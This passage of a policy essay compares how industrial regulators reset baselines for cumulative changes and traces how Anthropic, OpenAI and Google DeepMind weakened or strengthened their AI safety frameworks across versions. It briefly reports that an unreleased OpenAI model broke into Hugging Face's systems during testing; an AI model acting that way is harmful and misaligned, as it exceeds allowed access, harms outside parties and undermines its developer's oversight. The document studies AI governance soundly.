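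Environmental groups objected that owners could bundle "unrelated activities" into one project to include a convenient decrease. The NRC had a similar concern about combined changes. The groups also noted that step 1 lacks the conditions that step 2 places on decreases. The EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2024) proposed a new definition of a project and more record-keeping, but the agency withdrew the proposal in 2025. At a May 2026 hearing on the groups' legal challenge, one judge questioned how closely related a decrease had to be, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Probes Accountability in EPA Air Pollution Accounting Rule* (2026).

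The court upheld the rule in July 2026, reasoning in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (published by FindLaw) that a project which does not itself increase emissions cannot increase those of the whole site. That is true of the project's own effect, but it does not address the cumulative case in the table, where one below-threshold project follows another.

The case also showed that an offsetting decrease can come after the increase. The Tennessee Valley Authority has been building two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without a New Source Review permit, relying on emission cuts that will come when it retires existing units. Until then, both old and new units can run. If the turbines emitted 100 tons a year and the old units 300, the project would count as a reduction of 200 tons a year, but emissions could be 100 tons a year higher until the old units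 closed. The court held that a decrease need not be immediate, though it accepted that some uses of the rule might still be unlawful.

Owners may also soon be able to start building before they have a permit. In May 2026 the EPA proposed allowing this for parts of a site that emit nothing, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026). The NRC already lets operators install some modifications, at their own risk, before it approves their use. In both cases the regulator can still refuse, but that may be harder once the company has spent the money.

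### What restarts the count

The five-year window also acts as a reset, because an increase from six years ago no longer counts. Other industries restart the count for different reasons, only some of which involve a full review.

| What restarts the count | Example | What an outside reviewer must examine first | Full review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own update | A new figure in a nuclear plant's safety analysis report | Nothing | No |
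| The passage of time | The five-year window for air pollution | Nothing | No |
| Outside approval | FDA clearance of a modified device | The change and most unreviewed changes since the last clearance | Largely, but only back to the last clearance |
| Meeting newer standards in part | An FAA upgrade after a significant change | The changed and affected areas, with exceptions | Only of those areas |
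| Meeting newer standards throughout | A new type certificate | The whole aircraft | Yes |

The operator's own update is the weakest reset, but it is useful because engineers need to know, for example, that a pump now delivers 500 gallons a minute instead of 700. The problem comes from also using that record to judge the next change. An operator could keep both the current figure and the one the NRC last reviewed, with little extra work where both are already recorded.

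Timing can be useful evidence of a company's intentions, since projects that are years apart are less likely to have been planned together. But the gap between projects does not show whether their combined effect is acceptable, because a furnace emits as much in its sixth year as in its fourth. Under the periodic safety reviews that the IAEA recommends for nuclear plants, operators must re-examine old changes after ten years instead of disregarding them.

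How well an outside approval resets the baseline depends on what the reviewer had to consider. An NRC licence amendment, unlike an FDA clearance, may concern a single modification. Once the operator has made that modification, the amended plant becomes the baseline for later changes, even though the approval does not show that anyone weighed all the small unreviewed changes that came earlier.

Requiring the manufacturer to meet standards written since the original design adds a check that the other resets lack. If only part of the aircraft is upgraded to those standards, the rest doesn't get that check. Even the FAA committee's additional reference designs could meet rules that were already some years old.

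Even a full review does not keep a design close to the original. According to the FAA's committee, thrust grew by more than 400% from the J-3 Piper Cub, a light aircraft, to the final version of its successor, the PA-18. Part of that growth came after the manufacturer obtained a second type certificate, but the J-3's thrust had already nearly tripled under a single certificate.

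## How AI safety frameworks have changed across versions

An AI developer can reset the baseline for measuring cumulative changes more easily than an aircraft maker can, because it writes its own safety framework and can replace it without a regulator's approval. Some laws now require developers to publish and justify their revisions, but the companies still choose most of the commitments. To tell whether a series of revisions has weakened a framework, a reader must first work out what each version required.

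Three companies have the most useful records of these changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions since May 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published two versions since December 2023 and a related document in 2026. All three frameworks cover models that could help someone make biological weapons and models that could automate AI research.

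### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

In the table, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an oversight body separate from the board.

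| Version | What triggers the commitment | What Anthropic must do | Wording | Who checks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A model is about to reach a level whose safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | Firm | Anthropic, including the new Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic might loosen the rules if other developers act recklessly |
| 2.0 (October 2024, large revision) | A model reaches a capability threshold without the required safeguards | Not train or deploy it | Firm, but with fewer fixed tests | The chief executive and the officer decide; an outside firm checks procedure about once a year | Anthropic might lower the safeguards if a competitor passes the threshold without equivalent ones |
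| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | As before, with some thresholds added or split | As before | As before, but the security standard covers fewer insiders | As before | As before |
| 3.0 (February 2026, large revision) | A model can automate AI research, and competitors are either well behind or demonstrably safe | Delay as needed | Firm in those two situations only | As before; the board and the trust must also approve some decisions | The duty lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead |
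| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | As in 3.0, but Anthropic twice revises the definition of automating AI research | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0, with a clearer statement that Anthropic may also pause in other situations | The trust can also request an outside review | As in 3.0 |

Almost all of the weakening happened at once, in February 2026, so it is a poor example of gradual erosion. Anthropic (2026) described version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite", and even a reader comparing it only with version 2.2 would have seen the difference.

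Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.
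- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's duty to pause does not cover a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations outside that duty, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. So the new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

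*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The old wording supports this, but a rule that may change still applies until it does, and the rewrite removed the rule before the situation in the warning had arisen. GovAI gave the new version a mixed assessment and worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments.

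The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must acknowledge any significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models mean Anthropic adds little to the total. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Outsiders therefore get more information about the risks than before, but less assurance about what Anthropic will do if those risks are high.

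### The threshold for automating AI research

Smaller revisions are better evidence about gradual change. Several concern how Anthropic decides whether AI has begun to automate AI research. Such automation could make other dangerous capabilities arrive much faster.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model can significantly advance AI development | Stronger safeguards |
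| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower level: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: it can dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities | Stronger safeguards; at the lower level, also a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the main risks of models pursuing the wrong goals |
| 3.0 (February 2026, large revision) | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | The duties to delay; outside review of heavily redacted reports |
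| 3.1 (April 2026) | The overall pace of AI progress doubles; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The pace doubles compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI; or models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | As in 3.0 |

In every version, Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it has found this increasingly hard. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level in version 2.2, but admitted that this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold in version 3.0.

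Anthropic made the April change because readers had found the wording of version 3.0 ambiguous. In July it decided that a large AI speedup of research would not cross the threshold if the overall pace stayed the same because other sources of progress were drying up.

The policy illustrates the pace of progress with "effective" computing power, which combines extra hardware with better algorithms. If this normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Suppose that growth without AI's help would fall to threefold a year, and that AI's help brings it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before, so this part of the threshold is not crossed.

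This makes sense if the purpose is to detect runaway acceleration, because progress that has stayed steady may well remain steady. But both duties to delay, and the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, also apply only to models that cross this threshold. A technical revision to the threshold's definition can therefore postpone several safeguards at once without changing the wording of the sections on delay and review.

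The total change since March 2025 is large. The lower level then referred to the work of an entry-level researcher, whereas version 3.4 refers to the whole research staff or the pace of the entire field. Most of this change came from the February rewrite, not the later edits. Versions 3.0 and later also have a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, which covers some of the same danger at a lower level of capability.

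### Rules that Anthropic found hard to follow

The first version of Anthropic's policy included an explicit safety margin. Anthropic had to design its tests so that a model that passed would still be below the dangerous level with six times as much effective computing power. It had to test again after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and at least every three months. Testing at each fourfold increase would leave a remaining margin of a factor of 1.5.

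After a year, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It completed one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.
- It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer.

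Anthropic judged that each of these posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict accurately how large a buffer was needed.

Both reasons are plausible, and a margin that nobody can measure gives little protection. But the revision resembles the feedwater example, in which a nuclear operator changed the figure in the safety analysis report instead of fixing its weak pumps. Anthropic had failed to meet a deadline and a margin, and it returned to compliance partly by relaxing the rules, though it replaced the buffer with a more general duty to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

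Minor revisions since then have both loosened and tightened the requirements. In May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the list of people that Anthropic's "ASL-3" security measures had to stop. The measures no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous exemption covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. The change was to a footnote, but it affected what the company had to have ready, because Anthropic activated these security measures eight days later.

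Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 tightened one requirement and loosened another. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public report, but it has to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees rather than everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic loosened the sharing rule because it wanted to keep very sensitive information within a smaller group as the company grew.

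Anthropic has also set itself non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and has promised not to make a goal easier simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and deadline of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed, so readers can compare a result with the original goal without searching through old documents. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic completed it in October 2026, about three months early.

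### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the original version of December 2023 limited the development and deployment of models based on their risk. *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) changed how those limits worked.

| Version | What triggers the commitment | What OpenAI must do | Wording | Who checks | Exceptions |
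|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta (December 2023) | The risk remaining after safeguards is "high" or "critical" | Not deploy a model in either group; not develop a "critical" one further | Firm | An internal Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides, and the board can overrule it | None based on competitors' conduct |
| 2 (April 2025, large revision) | A model's capability is "High" or "Critical" | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment and, for Critical models, during development too | Firm about having safeguards, but OpenAI judges whether they are sufficient | As before, though leadership can act without the group; a board committee can reverse decisions | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without them |

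The 2025 version strengthened some parts of the framework. Under the beta, good safeguards could lower a model's risk score. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI first assesses what the model can do and then has to show separately that the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the update's aims as a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance for staff.

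The more focused framework also covered less. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and dropped a programme for identifying new categories of risk. A new exception allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements in response to a competitor, but only if it acknowledged the adjustment publicly, kept its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and found that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

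In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It includes a section on how OpenAI approves and assesses changes to the framework. The new document left the older commitments in place, since OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

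Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards suitable for that level. This requirement became relevant in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

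Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused some of its training and required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company also announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building.

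On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described the safeguards for it, more than 16 months after OpenAI had promised them. OpenAI acted more strictly in August than it had before, but until September outsiders had no specific standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

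Google DeepMind's framework is based on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. From version 2.0, the company had to make a safety case, like the one for the Nimrod, before deploying a model at such a level.

| Version | What triggers the commitment | What Google DeepMind must do | Wording | Who checks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
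| 1.0 (May 2024) | Tests give early warning that a model is close to a critical level | Draw up a response plan; if safeguards are not ready, put work on hold or take other precautions | Firm about the aim, flexible about the means | Google DeepMind, which was still exploring a role for outsiders | The company expected to revise the framework as it learned more |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | A model reaches a critical level | Make a safety case before general release and keep it up to date | "Will" update the safety case | Internal councils, three of them named | Adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
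| 3.0 (September 2025) | As before, with harmful manipulation added and several levels defined less precisely | As before, and also for some large internal uses of models that speed up AI research | "May" update the safety case | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The company may consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models |

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is difficult to classify as stronger or weaker. It covered more risks, but it also replaced several specific commitments with general ones. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced it for the company and emphasised the wider coverage, which they presented alongside a refinement of how the company assessed risks.

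Google DeepMind mostly strengthened its Frontier Safety Framework in version 3.1, published in April 2026. The update added new capability levels and raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, requiring protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups as well. In an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk judged the update an improvement overall, but found the new governance section thin and thought the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

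### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

The most detailed critical assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), from SaferAI. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments score higher than those qualified by words such as "may".

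The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. This suggests that many gaps come from choice rather than a lack of known methods, although a smaller company may find it easier to make promises it will never have to keep.

Google DeepMind and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, revised their frameworks during the study. SaferAI found that both companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. The table lists some of the changes. "Red teams" are experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

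| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | External red teams test the safeguards | xAI "may" give such teams unredacted documents | Outside verification and audit |
| xAI | xAI notifies law enforcement immediately | xAI "may" notify law enforcement | Escalation and information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | Red-teaming and revised threat models lead to updates of the safety case | The company may update it if monitoring makes this necessary | Monitoring of safeguards |
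| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up substantially, for example twofold, from 2020–2024 rates | AI research speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | Definition of thresholds and of acceptable risk |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does so | Independent advice and challenge |

Each edit is small, and several replace a single word or remove a number. These edits resemble gradual erosion more than Anthropic's rewrite does, but each company made its changes in one revision, and two versions are too few to show a trend. Stelling and colleagues identified which scores fell but did not publish the frameworks' total scores before and after, so their analysis shows the direction of the changes better than the size.

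They objected to companies revising their frameworks without giving reasons, rather than to revision itself. A company may have learned that a commitment was badly designed, or may have simplified its public text while keeping the same internal practice, and they argued that outsiders could not tell which had happened without an explanation. They cited Anthropic's version 3.0 as a better example because the company explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral commitment to pause. Such an explanation helps readers judge the change but does not reinstate the commitment.

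The scores have several limitations, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge:

- They measure what a company has written and not what it does. A careful company with a brief document can score worse than a careless one with a detailed document.
- They reward the presence of a process, however well or badly it works. A company can score well for defining a threshold that is far too high.
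- They depend on judgement, for example about whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). Several researchers checked the scores and published their reasoning.
- SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, to write its framework, which came third with 24%.
- Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, so it does not reflect the 2026 rewrite.

How strong a framework looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. Google DeepMind's score for monitoring its safeguards fell because "will" had become "may", but at 75% it was still the highest of any company, because the others had written even less.

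Rankings also depend on what the assessors include. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than the frameworks, and the edition SaferAI used for comparison had 33 indicators in six areas. The index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments. Neither ranking directly measures how far a company has moved from its original commitments, since a framework can lose some of them and still rank above its competitors'.

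A company's conduct can also change before the text of its framework does, or without any change to the text. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the model documentation it had promised in its framework. The model's cyber capabilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the next month, omitted those thresholds. By contrast, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Two days after that report, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy.

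## Judging an AI framework revision against the original commitment

The latest revision of Anthropic's policy changed one threshold and some disclosure rules. Since the first version, however, a firm promise to pause has shrunk to a duty that applies in two situations. Both comparisons are accurate, but a reader who starts from the previous version would probably disagree with one who starts from the first about how worrying the latest revision is.

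The industrial rules suggest comparing a revised framework with the previous version, the last version that passed an independent full review, the original commitment, and a fixed limit set outside the framework. Applying all four comparisons to AI is an inference from other industries. The published proposals on AI frameworks mostly concern how clearly a company reports its latest changes.

### Four possible reference points

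Comparing a revision with the previous version is the equivalent of 10 CFR 50.59 for nuclear plants. It shows what the company has just decided, while outsiders can still question the people responsible. It also catches the removal of promises added after the original version. If a company adds outside audits in its third version and drops them in its fifth, comparing the fifth version with the first shows no change.

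The last independently reviewed version can serve as a reference point, like the FDA's last cleared device. If a company discovers that one of its safety tests doesn't work, and an outside panel with the power to refuse accepts a replacement, the company should not have to keep explaining years later why the old test is gone. However, this requires such a panel, and AI developers approve their own revisions.

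The original commitment resembles the reference type design proposed for aircraft. The best reason to judge revisions against it is that people relied on it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic compares the rewrite to a website that promises never to share private messages and then amends its privacy policy so that it can. This is one person's account, and the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but employees, customers and lawmakers may have made decisions based on the first version.

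A sensible rule, though no source proposes it, would be to judge each commitment against the version of the framework in which it first appeared. This may not be version 1.0. Google DeepMind first promised a safety case before general release in the second version of its framework, so a comparison with the first version would miss any later weakening of that promise.

A fixed outside limit works like the cumulative risk target for newer reactors. The company could revise its framework as often as it liked, provided the total risk stayed below the limit. Stelling and colleagues favour an explicit risk tolerance, a stated maximum for the probability and severity of harm, partly because it makes weakened standards visible. Without one, a company defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. But all 12 companies in their study scored below 25% on defining a tolerance,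 and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes competitor exceptions, under which competitors' actions can move such a limit. The reference point then depends on what the least careful competitor does, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards across the industry could weaken together.

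### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). If the developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law does not define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change counts.

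A developer can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For every update to a framework, however small, the code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Which revisions count | Material modifications | All updates |
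| What the developer must write | A justification | A changelog, with a version number and date |
| Who sees the revised framework | The public, with some redactions | The EU's AI Office, without redactions; the public may get a summary |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after internal approval |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs that the framework is inadequate |
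| Comparison with anything older than the previous version | Not required | Not required |

The bottom row means that a company could weaken its framework every year and comply with both sets of rules on reporting revisions without ever describing the total change. The yearly assessment under the EU Code covers more than a changelog. The company must consider whether the framework suits its models now and over the next 12 months, and list any failures to follow the framework since the last assessment. But it does not have to assess how much the framework has changed since it was first written.

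SB 53 also holds a company only to its current promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a reason to rewrite it first. It would have to justify the rewrite in public, which fits the lawmakers' stated aim of creating more transparency. But they also wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

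The EU Code comes closer to setting an outside limit. A company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must include a safety margin in that judgement. However, the company defines acceptable risk in the same framework as its safeguards, so it can revise both together. The Code restrains this by requiring every framework to be at least "state-of-the-art", a standard that may rise as research advances but depends partly on what other developers do.

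For the models themselves, the Code does use an older reference point. A company can skip some requirements, such as outside testing, if a new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. Models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the requirements it skipped. The Code has no such reference point for frameworks, though the same idea could apply to them.

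### Whether readers can find the changes

A reader could in principle work out the total change by combining the company's explanations of each revision. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments from one version to the next in the public frameworks of 12 developers. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a commitment had become stronger or weaker.

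Eight revisions came with an account of what had changed, but these accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes. In about half of these cases, the account mentioned the general type of commitment but left the reader to find the change. For the rest, which made up 30% of all the material changes, it gave no indication. The accounts failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone hid these changes on purpose, since the people who write the accounts may be keener to describe what is new.

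Zhu found that even Anthropic's long explanation of its February 2026 rewrite left out 58 of the 86 material changes. One was that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. For five smaller revisions, Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

Zhu therefore proposes an "enumeration duty", which would require a company to list every material change to a commitment, say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text. Zhu warns that an auditor who has only the current version "inherits every silent change as the new baseline". The outdated safety analysis report at Millstone caused a similar problem.

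Other proposals focus on recording changes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a tracker that logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gained a changelog section between its August and November versions.

These proposals would make each change easier to see, but readers would still have to work out their combined effect. A list of changes could also include a column with the company's original wording of each commitment, though Zhu does not suggest this. The extra work seems manageable, since Anthropic already does something similar for its roadmap goals.

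Judging a revision against the original commitment also requires access to the old versions. Zhu could not retrieve three known versions and found nine cases in which a company had changed a file without giving it a new version number or address. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years, but its section on frameworks does not require them to keep old versions online.

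### A constructed example

Imagine a developer that makes the following commitment in version 1 of its framework:

- Trigger: a model scores at least 50% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons.
- Action: the developer withdraws the model until better safeguards are ready.
- Deadline: it does so within 7 days.
- Verifier: an outside laboratory confirms that the new safeguards work.
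- Exceptions: hospitals may keep using the model.

Over the next four versions, the developer raises the trigger to 60%, replaces withdrawal with a restriction to approved customers, extends the deadline to 30 days, and lets its own staff, rather than the laboratory, check the safeguards.

Suppose a revision needs a full review if at least two features are weaker than at the reference point. An outside panel carries out any review and accepts the revision. Separately, a regulator has set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the yearly chance that the model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. The estimated chance starts at 0.2 in 10,000 and rises with each revision. All these numbers are invented.

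| Reference point | Version 2: higher trigger | Version 3: restriction only | Version 4: longer deadline | Version 5: internal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 1 weaker: passes | 1 weaker: passes | 1 weaker: passes | 1 weaker: passes |
| Last fully reviewed version | 1 weaker: passes | 2 weaker: review | 1 weaker: passes | 2 weaker: review |
| Original commitment | 1 weaker: passes | 2 weaker: review | 3 weaker: review | 4 weaker: review |
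| Outside limit (1 in 10,000) | 0.3: passes | 0.5: passes | 0.8: passes | 1.3: exceeds limit |

If the developer always compares a revision with the previous version, no change requires review. Under version 5, a model that scores 55% stays on general sale, whereas under version 1 the developer would have had to withdraw it from everyone except hospitals within a week. Comparing with the last reviewed version gives the panel two chances to object, but each time the panel sees only the two newest changes unless it chooses to look further back.

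Comparing each revision with the original commitment prompts the most reviews and takes every change since then into account. Using the outside limit requires no review until version 5, by which time the estimated risk is more than six times its original level. That may be acceptable if the limit is sound and the estimates are good, but if either is wrong, the earlier reviews would have been useful.

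Now suppose that version 5 also removes the exception for hospitals, and that the developer may subtract this improvement from the number of weakened features:

| Reference point | Weaker features in version 5 | After subtracting the improvement | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 1 | 0 | Still passes |
| Last fully reviewed version | 2 | 1 | Passes instead of needing review |
| Original commitment | 4 | 3 | Still needs review |
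| Outside limit | Not counted | Risk still 1.3 in 10,000 | Still exceeds limit |

The subtraction lets the developer avoid a review, but removing the hospitals' exception improves little, because since version 3 hospitals have been able to keep the model by becoming approved customers. Restoring the 7-day deadline would have reversed a real loss, yet the count treats both improvements the same. Air-pollution rules avoid this problem by allowing offsets only within the same pollutant. A similar rule for frameworks might allow an improvement to cancel a loss only in the same feature of the same commitment.

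The industry's record also looks different depending on how improvements are counted. Zhu found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 newly added commitments also count as changes, the share falls to about 48%. Some of the additions may be valuable, but promising to publish a report does not make up for dropping a promise to pause.

### If the original was a mistake

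Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's rewrite, gives the most detailed argument against treating the original as a standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he always saw the first policy as a "v1" that Anthropic would improve. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad.

Karnofsky's main example is that the old policy seemed to require protecting much more capable models from thieves backed by a government. Anthropic's leaders thought such models might arrive within two years, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good.

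Karnofsky also says he felt enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed the threshold, because the opposite finding could have forced Anthropic to stop. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but a strict promise can make it harder to assess risk honestly. He has inside knowledge of the problem, though he is also defending his own work.

These are good arguments against making a first version permanent, but weaker ones against using it for comparison. Once changes crossed a cumulative threshold, a rule could require the company to explain the total change or obtain an outside review, without forbidding the revision. A reviewer could then agree that the old security requirement was unrealistic, and Anthropic could drop it. This arrangement, again an inference from industrial rules, would use the original to decide when someone must examine the total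 change, which would then be judged on its merits.

Karnofsky might accept part of this, since he wants revisions to receive significant scrutiny and to face some friction, though less than version 3.0 did. Judging a revision on its merits also requires knowing everything that has changed. But a rule that triggers a review only when commitments become weaker subjects loosening to more scrutiny than tightening. The justification is that a company gains commercially from loosening its own safety rules, so its judgement needs more checking when it does.

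But a required explanation may have little effect. Karnofsky quotes an early METR proposal for companies that keep developing dangerous models because their competitors will not stop. These companies would have to tell employees, the board and the authorities explicitly that continuing was no longer safe. He now doubts that such an announcement would cause much alarm. Other developers might learn only that they could drop inconvenient commitments without consequences. An outside review is therefore more useful than an explanation if the reviewer can publish an unfavourable conclusion.

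Rules written by outsiders become obsolete too. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the EU Code recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with input from independent experts, and a way to make emergency changes in rare cases. An AI company would need a similar emergency provision so that it could immediately drop a safety test found to leak dangerous information and have the change reviewed afterwards.

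### If the company promised more than its competitors

Measuring revisions against the original commitment can also be unfair. Suppose one company makes ten strong commitments and later weakens three, while another makes two vague ones and never changes them. Only the first company triggers a review, even though it still has the better framework.

Judging revisions against the original commitment could discourage companies from making ambitious commitments in the first place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that eight of the 12 published policies set conditions for halting development. The other four companies had no such commitment to weaken. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to object so strongly to later changes. Companies now writing their first framework may make weaker commitments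 for the same reason.

Assessors could reduce the unfairness by reporting both how strong a framework is now and how far it has moved. SaferAI's scores provide the first result, so a company with a weak framework could not look good merely by leaving it alone. Zhu suggests that anyone who scores a framework should name the version and score it again after each revision. Readers could then follow both results. Reporting them would not force the second company to promise more, because that would take a legal minimum.

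Companies would still have an incentive to promise less when they are unsure about a commitment. One solution, which none of these sources proposes, is to let companies mark a new commitment as a trial with an end date. Letting it lapse on that date would not count as a weakening. Companies might then call everything a trial, but outsiders would at least know from the start which promises they could rely on.

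### Words have no common unit

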